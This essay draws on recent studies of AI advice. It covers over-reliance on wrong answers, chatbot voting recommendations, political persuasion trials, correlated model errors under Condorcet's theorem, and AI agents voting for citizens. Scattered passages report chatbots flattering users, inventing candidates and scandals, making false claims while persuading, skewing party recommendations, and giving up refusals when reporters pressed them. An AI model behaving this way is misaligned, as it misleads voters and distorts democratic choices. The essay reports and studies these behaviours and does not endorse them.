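Following advice is often sensible, so it is hard to tell from these studies whether people follow it too much. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided this problem by deliberately using wrong advice. In five experiments, a total of 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time.

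| Experiment | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, AI available |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: could ask a live AI model | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: could ask for a wrong answer prepared in advance | 44% | 3% |
| 2: also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 2, with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 3, with a reminder of the money before each question | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer appeared without asking | 35% | 1% |
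| 4, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

People with access to the AI almost stopped saying they didn't know. They were right about a third as often as people without it, but in the second experiment, when no money was involved, their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Participants won 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain by answering only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. People with the AI answered too often because they overestimated their chances. Their confidence averaged about 74, so answering made sense by their own estimate. People without AI also answered too often, since they answered roughly four questions in five even though their confidence averaged about 38.

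People were more careful when money was at stake. In the third experiment, the stakes reduced the number of times people consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised correct answers from 11% to 16%, still well below the 27% that people managed without AI for the same money. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but it did not. In the British trial people seemed indifferent to the stakes, but the stakes were not randomly assigned, so the film experiments are better evidence that people rely on AI less when more is at stake.

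The experiments don't show how often AI misleads people in practice. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash on some of the questions, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. Trusting a fluent answer may work well most of the time, but the experiments put people in a situation where it was bound to fail and they had no cue that it was failing. Buijsman and colleagues identified this lack of warning as a weakness when they compared AI systems with hospital scanners.

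People do reject some bad advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked participants to judge everyday moral dilemmas before and after hearing from a language model. In one of their three studies, the model gave good reasons for its recommendation, obviously absurd reasons or no reasons. Absurd reasons appeared to make the advice less persuasive, but good reasons worked no better than none. If the reasons had convinced people, good ones should have helped. It looks more as though people deferred unless something was obviously wrong. This kind of check would not have caught the errors in the film experiments, because a wrong uniform colour is plausible.

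It is less clear that people trust AI more than they would trust another person. Valerio Capraro, one of the film researchers, said in IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* that people usually move only part of the way towards a human adviser's opinion, whereas his participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether". But his experiments had no human adviser for comparison, and questions about details such as a film character's car left no intermediate answer to move to. Landes and colleagues compared human and AI advisers directly. Their participants rated the humans as more trustworthy, but the AI persuaded them just as much.

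### Whether people notice

Participants in the British trial knew that an AI was advising them, and those who reported following its advice had evidently noticed doing so. The trial therefore can't show whether an AI also influences people without their noticing, because asking them about it would miss any such cases.

The Anthropic experiment is more useful here because the researchers knew which way each agent leaned and could compare that with what the analysts said afterwards. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% said where the arguments came from. Some analysts may not have noticed the agent's influence, but an analyst can also know that an argument came from her software and see no need to credit it.

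The researchers also asked whose judgement the final recommendation reflected, and 52% of those who answered said it was more their own than the agent's. Some of them were probably right, since the agent influenced the recommendation much less than the choices of method. But the agent had swayed these analysts about as much as it had swayed those who thought it had led. Analysts who followed the agent closely were also about as confident in their conclusions as the rest. So neither their confidence nor their view of whose judgement had prevailed was a good guide to how much the agent had swayed them.

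People can also fail to notice influences that don't involve AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the estate agents' valuations as much as the students', despite the agents' experience. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

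People may also not notice how much they tell an AI. In the Google DeepMind study, the number of personal facts, feelings and opinions people disclosed rose fastest when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, but these people did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the others did. The difference was small, and the researchers treat it as exploratory.

People are even less likely to notice a problem when an AI acts for them and they see only the result. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* explains that each person had a budget of $100 and told the agent in a short interview what they wanted. The agents then haggled and closed deals without checking in. In a parallel test that the participants didn't know about,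 some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, and others on its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. People with the stronger model got objectively better outcomes, but people with the weaker one didn't notice their disadvantage. They had little chance of noticing, because they didn't see what a better agent would have got for the same item. The employees volunteered for the pilot, so they may have been unusually willing to let an AI act for them.

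### Whether they end up better off

Ruth would probably mind an unnoticed influence less if it improved her life. To look for an improvement, Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and satisfaction into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the difference had disappeared and both groups had roughly returned to their starting scores.

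People who followed the advice did report larger gains than people who ignored it, but the same was true in the hobby group. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better later, whatever the chatbot told them.

The conversations did no measurable harm either. Between 6% and 8% of participants developed signs of depression or anxiety or got noticeably worse, at similar rates in every group, including the one that talked about hobbies. The researchers screened each of the model's messages before it reached a participant and judged 0.09% potentially harmful. Without the screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message.

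Three-quarters of the participants in the trial said they acted on the chatbot's advice, but on average it left them no happier than a chat about hobbies did. This is evidence against using the number of people who follow advice as a measure of how much good it does. It doesn't establish that AI advice is unhelpful, because one short conversation about a fairly minor problem is unlikely to change how someone's life is going a few weeks later, and the trial used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

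After five days in the Google DeepMind study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert, a side effect that a well-being score would not capture. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking people fell among those whose chatbot had either a memory or no personal information, but not among those whose chatbot used the questionnaire. They suggest that a chatbot with survey data feels more like a machine and so is a poorer substitute for a friend. They also describe a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues, several of whom worked on the British advice trial. In the 2025 trial, a chatbot's memory had no effect on users' social and emotional health, though it made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool.

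Where a task has a right answer, the effect of following advice depends on its quality and on who receives it. In the film experiments, following advice made people much worse at the task. In the Anthropic experiment, analysts with an agent finished in a median of 65 minutes, against 90 for those without, and three of the 50 with an agent made serious errors of method, against six of the 11 without. The two groups aren't comparable, because analysts chose which to join and those without an agent had less experience on average.

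Skilled people have more to lose from following AI advice. The Transmitter also describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks possible tumours. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. They were in Ruth's position on the days when she felt sure. The job example assumed that she would overrule the adviser whenever that was the better choice, but the readers' results suggest that even experts may fail to do so.

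The example also assumed that Ruth had some idea how often her adviser was right. Landes and colleagues concluded that their participants treated each answer separately, without considering the model's past performance. If that is typical, people will hand over decisions to AI before it is superior, and they won't reliably keep for themselves the decisions it is worse at making.

Some harms from following AI advice don't fall on any particular person. Each analyst who sided with the agent ended up with a sound method, and the cooperative got competent advice. But according to The Insider, the researchers worry that preferences nobody chose could steer research and important policy decisions in this way. If ten teams use the same model to study the same programme, they may all pick the same measure of productivity and reach the same conclusion. A government would then be wrong to treat their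 agreement as ten independent findings.

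## Asking an AI how to vote

Fewer people consult AI about voting than about careers, but a few per cent of voters can decide a close election. A vote also differs from a career choice because it mostly affects other people.

### How many voters ask

Survey results depend on whether people are asked about using AI to find information or to choose whom to vote for. AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, surveyed 1,220 people before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025. According to its *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), 10% thought they were likely to ask an AI for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, and another 13% thought they might. The share who thought it likely was 17% among people aged 18 to 34 and 6% among those aged 55 and over. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, which is weaker evidence than a report of what they did.

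In two British surveys, few people said they had used AI to help them decide how to vote. Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen surveyed 2,137 UK adults in 2026 for *How AI is shaping elections*, published around the local elections of 7 May. They found that 20.3% got political information from chatbots, but only 4.5% had used AI to help them decide whom to vote for, and 14.1% were open to doing so in future. In Scotland, which elected its parliament that month, *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) found that 7% had used a chatbot to help them decide, rising to 13% of those aged 16 to 24. This age group was also the most likely to think that AI is politically biased. People who used AI for political information mostly gave practical reasons, such as speed.

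The best-known figure for the US midterms of November 2026 is that about one in five voters consulted chatbots for election news and voting. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cites this figure from a September survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation. Because the question covers election news, the figure is more comparable to the British 20.3% than to the 4.5%. The share of Americans who let a chatbot help them decide how to vote is probably well below a fifth.

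### Two voters and their ballots

NPR reports that Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours one September evening going through the midterm ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot declined to tell Johnson how to vote but offered to compare the candidates by criteria Johnson chose. Johnson's rule was to vote Republican unless the candidate belonged to Donald Trump's Make America Great Again movement, and in that case to vote for a Democrat or a third party. On immigration, where Johnson leans left, ChatGPT summarised the Republican senator's record. It found little on the Democratic challenger's views and did not substitute standard party positions for them.

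Johnson kept some influence by giving ChatGPT the criteria, but called it "a people pleaser" that praises whatever the user leans towards. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that such users may come away more confident without having learned much about the world.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes another voter, Taylor, who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor. Claude first linked to voter guides, then advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. This advice may not have served her aim. The top two candidates would advance to the next round, so the most useful vote against Pratt was for whichever of Bass and Raman was in more danger of finishing behind him. If Bass was safe, Taylor should have voted for Raman. Both women finished ahead of Pratt, so the choice didn't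 matter, but the example shows that advice can fail to serve a voter's aim even when she has stated it clearly.

### What chatbots recommend

Before the 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority compared voting advice from four well-known chatbots with that from Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that match users' positions with those of the parties. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). If the test evenly covered the positions of the fifteen national parties running, an accurate adviser would have put one of those two first in about 13% of cases.

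The two parties were the far-right PVV and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts their shares at 30% and 25%, and reports that they "hoovered up" users with any preference for the right or the left. The chatbots almost never named parties nearer the middle, such as the centre-right CDA, even when the user's answers matched that party's positions exactly (The Jakarta Post, 2025). A check for left-wing or right-wing bias would have missed this error, because it would have found the chatbots fairly balanced.

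This is stronger evidence of bad advice than most tests offer, because the researchers could check the answer against the voter's positions. It doesn't show how many real voters followed the advice, or whether newer models would do better. The authority ran a follow-up on the municipal elections of March 2026. Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* that the chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, which she attributes to a lack of information about local parties.

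In Spain, researchers asked five assistants 61 questions in four languages, making 1,220 queries in all. Each query named a public concern and requested a party, for example by asking which party to vote for if the main worry was housing. As UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?* explains, the assistants differed sharply:

| Assistant | Response in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Recommended a party in 43.2% of cases |
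| Grok | Recommended a party in 35.8% of cases |
| Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot | Refused in more than 90% of cases |

The Socialist party, PSOE, got the most recommendations in every language and on every platform. The conservative PP appeared in almost all the answers but received far fewer recommendations, and the far-right Vox received very few. Catalan and Basque nationalist parties came up more often when the researchers asked in Catalan or Basque.

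These recommendations are harder to call wrong. Someone who names housing as her main concern hasn't said whether she wants rent controls or lower taxes on builders, so no single party is the correct answer. To pick one, the assistant had to supply the missing view itself. It recommended PSOE so often that it seems to lean toward that party, but an honest reply would have been to ask what she wanted done about housing.

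BBC Insight's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* describes a test in Wales in which journalists asked chatbots to recommend parties for three fictional voters. The recommendations mostly agreed for two of them, whose political beliefs were based on research. The third, Lauren, was a lorry driver who rented a flat and worried about the cost of living and the health service. ChatGPT suggested Labour or Plaid Cymru for her, while Grok suggested Reform UK. The less voters tell a chatbot about themselves, the more the advice they get seems to depend on which chatbot they use.

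### Why refusing to recommend doesn't settle it

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes how, before the US midterms, reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. The reporters then claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a quick list, for example of the most left-leaning candidates on abortion. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI complied within two or three prompts, while Gemini kept declining.

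Tim Chambers, who runs tests of election answers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, calls these "leaky refusals". But it is hard to say what the chatbots should have refused. Which candidate is furthest left on abortion is a factual question, and a newspaper could print the answer. For a voter who has already decided to vote for that candidate, the answer is also a recommendation. The liberal voter with a firm view on abortion kept more control over the vote than Lauren did, even though both got a candidate's name.

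People disagree about whether chatbots should recommend candidates. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, told NPR that chatbots should explain where candidates stand but not recommend any. Erikson would allow recommendations but have independent auditors check them, and considers Brazil's blanket ban on chatbot voting advice excessive. Ahmed's rule would have spared Lauren an arbitrary answer, but it would have made little difference to the liberal voter, who could have inferred the recommendation from the list of positions.

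### When a chatbot argues for a candidate

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published trials that tested whether chatbots could change people's political views. David Rand of Cornell University was a senior author of both papers. The *Nature* trials covered the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates. They instructed the chatbots to be positive, respectful and fact-based, to acknowledge the person's views, and to make compelling arguments, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that conversations in the US trial lasted about six minutes.

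| Election | Participants | Shift among people who opposed the candidate (100-point scale) | Changed their stated vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris; 1.5 towards Trump | About 1 in 25 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points | About 1 in 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points | About 1 in 10 |

The figures for the shifts come from Cornell's own account, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), and those for changes in stated vote come from Rand's comments to AFP. Americans may have shifted less because they already had firm opinions of Donald Trump, who was running for the third time, but the trials weren't designed to explain the difference between countries.

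Rand told AFP that about a third of the effect remained a month later in the United States, which would reduce the 3.9-point shift to about 1.3 points. In Britain, where the *Science* trials took place, Rand said around half remained. The preprint of the *Science* paper gives slightly lower figures of 36% and 42% for conversations with GPT-4o.

The *Science* trials were much larger and dealt with policies instead of candidates. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with a language model, and measured how far their agreement with a stated position moved compared with a control group. The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies. Telling a model simply to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points on average, and telling it to focus on facts and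 evidence moved them by 10.6. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values were less persuasive than facts. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the *Nature* trials, chatbots also became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

A competent voter should change their mind in response to evidence, but some of the evidence in these studies was false. Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-checking rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to pack in information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They also told one model to make facts up, and it became no more persuasive. So falsehoods seem to be a by-product of asking a model for more claims than it can support, and participants responded to the number of claims whether or not they were true.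 In the *Nature* trials, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries, despite the instruction to stick to facts.

Rand points out that a set of true claims can still mislead by leaving things out. The analysts in Anthropic's coin-toss experiment also heard only one side's case.

### What newer models can do

The *Nature* and *Science* trials used models that are now well out of date. In June 2026, some of the same researchers repeated the *Science* design on ten UK policy issues with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and compared them with people. The study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.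 They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

The debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards but improved by only about one point, which could be chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to a similar length and speed. That advantage seems to come from how much relevant material it can produce in a few minutes, which no human canvasser can match in a text chat.

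*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment in which 5,267 people either chatted with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, on immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage. The chatbot and the advertisements were about equally persuasive. In the *Nature* trials, by contrast, the pro-Harris chatbot's estimated effect was roughly four times that of traditional advertisements. But that estimate relies on advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, whereas the *Framework* experiment tested chatbot and advertisements at the same time. The *Framework* experiment also used an older model and different issues from the 2026 trials, so the two can both be right, but its result suggests treating the comparison with advertisements cautiously.

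### From the trials to real elections

In all these trials the researchers told the AI to persuade, so it acted more like a party canvasser than an adviser. Ordinary chatbots have different instructions. Under OpenAI's election policy, for instance, ChatGPT should not hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge a user in one direction. The trials therefore show what a campaign, or a company that wanted to favour a candidate, could do with a chatbot, but not what happens when someone like Ruth asks her usual assistant about a levy.

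The Dutch test has the opposite limitation. It found skewed advice from chatbots that nobody had told to favour a party, but it didn't measure whether voters acted on it. A better experiment would send some undecided voters to an ordinary chatbot and others to a newspaper or a voting aid, then compare their choices. Even that would rely on what people said, because ballots are secret. Rand acknowledged that stated intentions are an imperfect guide. A person who says she has switched after a six-minute chat may switch back by election day.

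Rand also cautions that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about the *Science* trials, in which people held long conversations about policy as part of a paid survey. Few voters will do that with a campaign's chatbot. This is much less of an obstacle when a voter asks her own chatbot for advice on the ballot, because she starts the conversation herself.

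She may also be less on guard. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. The participants in the *Nature* trials expected to be persuaded, and their views still shifted. Someone who believes her assistant is neutral might shift further if it has a lean she doesn't suspect. So far, there is only weak evidence about ordinary use. In Yousefi and colleagues' survey, 10.1% of the people who had asked AI about a politician said they came away with a less favourable view, and 9.6% said they came away with a more favourable one.

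### Races that get little coverage

The case for asking a chatbot is strongest in local races. Tyler Black, a software executive in Nashville, told NPR that he didn't use chatbots for the House or Senate races but did use them for local candidates, about whom the shrinking local press offers little. Without a chatbot, such a voter may guess, follow the party label or leave the line blank. A voter who knows nothing about the candidates for county commissioner can't base her choice on her views about roads and zoning. A chatbot that tells her each candidate's positions lets her vote according to those views, which gives her influence she didn't have.

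Conventional voting aids can't easily fill this gap, because someone has to collect and check the candidates' positions in advance. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* argues that a language model with web search needs less of this preparation and can adapt its answers to what the user already knows. Erikson adds that conventional tools mostly attract educated people who already follow politics. A chatbot can also answer basic questions without making the user feel foolish.

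Chatbots have the least information about the races where voters most need help. A broadcaster reported that one voting aid in the Dutch municipal elections recommended parties that weren't standing. The Dutch government warned, in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house, that such tools remain unreliable even under very strict instructions. In Scotland, the think tank Demos found that chatbots had invented a candidate and an expenses scandal, according to Local Government Lawyer. Campaigns also write web pages for chatbots to find. In an obscure race, a handful of these pages could make up most of what a chatbot finds.

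It is uncertain how often chatbots get election facts wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a May 2026 study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. In October 2026, Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers. The two groups asked different chatbots different questions, and probably defined errors differently. In the October tests, 13.9% of answers about the practicalities of voting were wrong or out of date. Claude, for example, told a voter in Michigan that registration deadlines were later than they really were. Anthropic objected that part of the testing used a version of Claude without some of its safeguards, but the testers found similar results on the ordinary website.

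Voters can try to reduce these risks. Black checks one chatbot's answers against another's, although Batista has seen no evidence that this works. Lakshmi Iyer, a Democratic volunteer in Pennsylvania, used Claude to build a ballot website and had it draw only on candidates' own speeches and official sites. That guards against invented positions, but the website then relies on how candidates describe themselves.

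### What an accurate adviser would still take

Suppose Ruth had an adviser without these faults, one that had every candidate's record, favoured nobody and never flattered her. She could leave the factual questions about the transport levy to it, but she would still have to weigh better buses against higher taxes.

An AI adviser could ask a voter what she cares about and work out the rest, but a small change in her answers can change its recommendation. For example, she might agree with one council candidate on transport and housing, and with the other on policing. The adviser asks her to divide 100 points among the issues, and she gives 30 to transport, 25 to housing and 45 to policing. The first candidate wins by 55 to 45. If she had moved six points from housing to policing, the second would have won by 51 to 49.

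Few people know their own priorities to within six points. Ruth made up her numbers when the adviser asked for them, and she might have given different ones a day later or after a bad bus journey. Better information about the candidates wouldn't fix this. The adviser could warn her that the result is close, which would be more useful than naming a candidate, but then she would have to weigh the issues herself. The adviser also chose the three issues. StemWijzer's makers choose issues too, but every user sees the same list and critics can object to it, whereas Ruth's list appears only in her conversation.

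Ruth might also have changed her mind about the levy after arguing with her sister, who can't afford a car. People often work out their political views in arguments like this. If an AI adviser takes Ruth's stated priorities as fixed, she can vote without having that argument, and her vote would accurately express views she had never had to defend.

Matheson's point about understanding also applies after the election, because voters judge politicians as well as choosing them. If Ruth voted for a councillor without knowing why, she can't tell four years later whether the councillor has let her down. She could ask the adviser, but then it would be judging both the councillor's promises and performance for her.

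Ruth has less to gain from a perfect adviser here than she did with the job offers. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a better vote would hardly change her life. That weakens Krook's claim that deciding for oneself becomes irrational, since Ruth loses almost nothing by relying on her own judgement. But she also gains almost nothing by spending an evening studying the ballot, so she has little reason to do it. Political scientists call this rational ignorance, and it makes a chatbot that does the studying in two minutes attractive. People may therefore let an AI decide their votes more readily than their careers, even though the election result matters far more than any one person's job.

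## One adviser for many voters, and AI agents that vote for a citizen

If many voters take advice from the same AI, its mistakes can decide elections, even when its advice makes each voter more likely to vote well.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than the people in it. Suppose a group votes on two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same better-than-even chance of picking the correct one, and their mistakes are independent, like those of Ruth and her job adviser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that, under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

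This happens because independent mistakes mostly cancel out. If 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time, about 551 vote correctly on average, and that number typically varies by about 16 either way. The majority is wrong only if 500 or fewer vote correctly, which is below the average by more than three times the typical variation. So the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose all 1,001 voters follow one adviser that is right 90% of the time. Each voter's success rate rises from 55% to 90%. But the voters are now right or wrong together, so the majority is also right only 90% of the time. The risk of a wrong result rises from less than one in a thousand to one in ten.

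Most of the harm occurs with far fewer followers than that. When the adviser errs, all its followers vote wrongly and everyone else has to outvote them. If a share *f* of voters follows the adviser, the expected share of correct votes is then 0.55 × (1 − *f*). This falls below half once *f* exceeds 1 − 0.5/0.55, or about 9%.

| Voters who follow the adviser | Majority right when the adviser errs | Majority right overall |
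|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 50 (5%) | 93% | 99.3% |
| 91 (9%) | 50% | 95% |
| 150 (15%) | 1% | 90% |
| All 1,001 | 0% | 90% |

If 15% of voters follow the adviser, the majority is hardly more reliable than if everyone did, even though the other 85% still judge for themselves. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) generalizes this limit to voters who each copy an "opinion leader" with some probability. Its limit is also about 9% for voters who are right 55% of the time, and it is lower for less reliable voters, at about 4% for those who are right 52% of the time.

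In the British surveys, no more than 7% of people had used AI to help them decide how to vote. They didn't all use the same chatbot or do what it suggested, so the share following any single adviser was much smaller. But fewer than half of voters following one adviser would be enough to reach the limit.

### Voters who were never independent

The 99.9% figure overstates how reliable real electorates are. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another in the voting booth, but they have already read the same newspapers and heard the same party broadcasts. If a misleading report about the levy's cost reaches everyone, most voters may get it wrong, however many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic version of the theorem, in which larger groups are still more likely to be right, but even an enormous group can be no more reliable than the evidence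 its members share.

An AI adviser would therefore replace some shared influences with another, which might be an improvement. That depends on how often voters' sources make the same mistakes. The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that having opinion leaders doesn't by itself determine whether voters are independent. Rival parties and newspapers often mislead people in opposite directions, so some of their errors cancel out. If each of the 1,001 voters followed a different adviser, and the advisers made independent mistakes, the majority would almost never be wrong.

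Voters can choose from several AI models, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to classify each pair by whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen. If the models had made independent mistakes, a majority vote among them would have been right about 94% of the time. It was actually right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model.

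Kohli expresses this as a number of independent voters. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard formula, nine models with this correlation are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent voters. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 2.6.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were known by then. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. These models are now old, and forecasting isn't the same as recommending a candidate, but the chatbots in the Dutch test also shared a bias towards two parties.

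Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to people. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 179 questions were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. People's forecasts on them moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than they would have if people were simply learning the truth. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them, and less than a voter who has never heard of any of the candidates for county commissioner.

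Shared errors also make it less useful to check one chatbot against another, as Tyler Black did in Nashville. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent models would have been right 99.99% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that if 20 independent advisers were each right 90% of the time, there would be at least two on each side in about 61% of cases, even though the majority would almost never be wrong. So if a voter asks many chatbots and they always agree, the chatbots may be making the same mistakes.

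### Elections without a correct answer

Condorcet's theorem applies only when one option is correct, so it covers the factual questions about the levy but perhaps not the choice between better buses and lower taxes. Sasahara and colleagues also limit their analysis to questions with a correct answer, and warn that an AI system can hide legitimate disagreement from its users by treating a contested issue as settled.

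Elections also give people with conflicting interests a peaceful way to decide who governs, and they let voters remove a government they dislike. An electorate can do both even if it is wrong about the buses. The theorem therefore can't show whether a democracy is better or worse off overall when its voters take advice from AI.

It still applies to the factual beliefs behind people's votes. Suppose a popular chatbot overestimates how many people will use the new buses. Ruth and her neighbours may weigh buses against taxes differently and each make up their own mind, but the error pushes all of them towards voting yes.

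### When it helps to agree

Shared advice can be useful when people need to act together. Ben Goldhaber argues in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* that AI advisers could help humanity avoid disasters. His main example is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever more capable successors and progress gets out of control. He says people must trust their advisers, the advisers must deserve that trust by reasoning reliably, and the advisers must share enough standards of reasoning for people and other advisers to trust their conclusions.

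If the danger were real, each adviser would warn its user and work out that other people's advisers were giving the same warning. People may support a measure that requires sacrifice only if they expect most others to support it too. Goldhaber thinks that knowing others had received the same warning could stop a race to build superintelligence, and that governments with similar advice could find stable agreements. He opposes building advisers to promote a particular policy, because nobody could then trust them.

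Shared reasoning would also spread a mistake to everyone at once, and people who had coordinated around the mistake would be harder to talk out of it. Goldhaber himself worries that advisers might flatter their users, that companies might train the advisers to play down the risks of AI, and that it might be too hard to check whether their advice is wise. He also worries that the arrangement could be a first step towards disempowering human decision-makers.

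Goldhaber adds in a later essay, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, that some groups might listen to cautious models while others raced ahead. He suggests that outside institutions, such as structured debate and new scientific bodies, could help hold the system together. Such institutions could also reduce shared errors. Scientists share methods but catch one another's mistakes, partly because they run separate experiments. AI advisers could likewise share standards of reasoning while gathering and checking evidence separately. Kohli's results suggest that using models from different companies isn't enough to achieve this.

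### An agent for every citizen

Voters who take advice still cast their own votes, but in augmented democracy, an idea César Hidalgo introduced in 2018, each citizen trains a personal software agent that may vote for them. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) explains the appeal in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. Voters now have to choose between parties and candidates that each offer a bundle of policies. An agent could instead consider each proposal separately, which Ruth doesn't have time to do.

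Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes that these agents vote on all legislation, which would make direct democracy practical in a large country. Citizens would decide how much freedom to give their agents and when to step in themselves. The proposal depends on developers first solving problems such as bias and errors, but some concerns would remain even then. People who bear no responsibility for the results might vote capriciously, and digital voting could threaten the secrecy of the ballot. Lavi's most pressing worry is that the people with the power to set up such a system would lose that power by doing so. Lavi's only reply is that a small chance of success makes the model worth developing.

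Gudiño-Rosero and co-authors tested how well language models can predict which policies people prefer. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers on the website Brazucracia compared pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The data cover 267 people, 67 proposals and 8,719 choices. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) six models on the choices of half the participants, then had them predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 76.7% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

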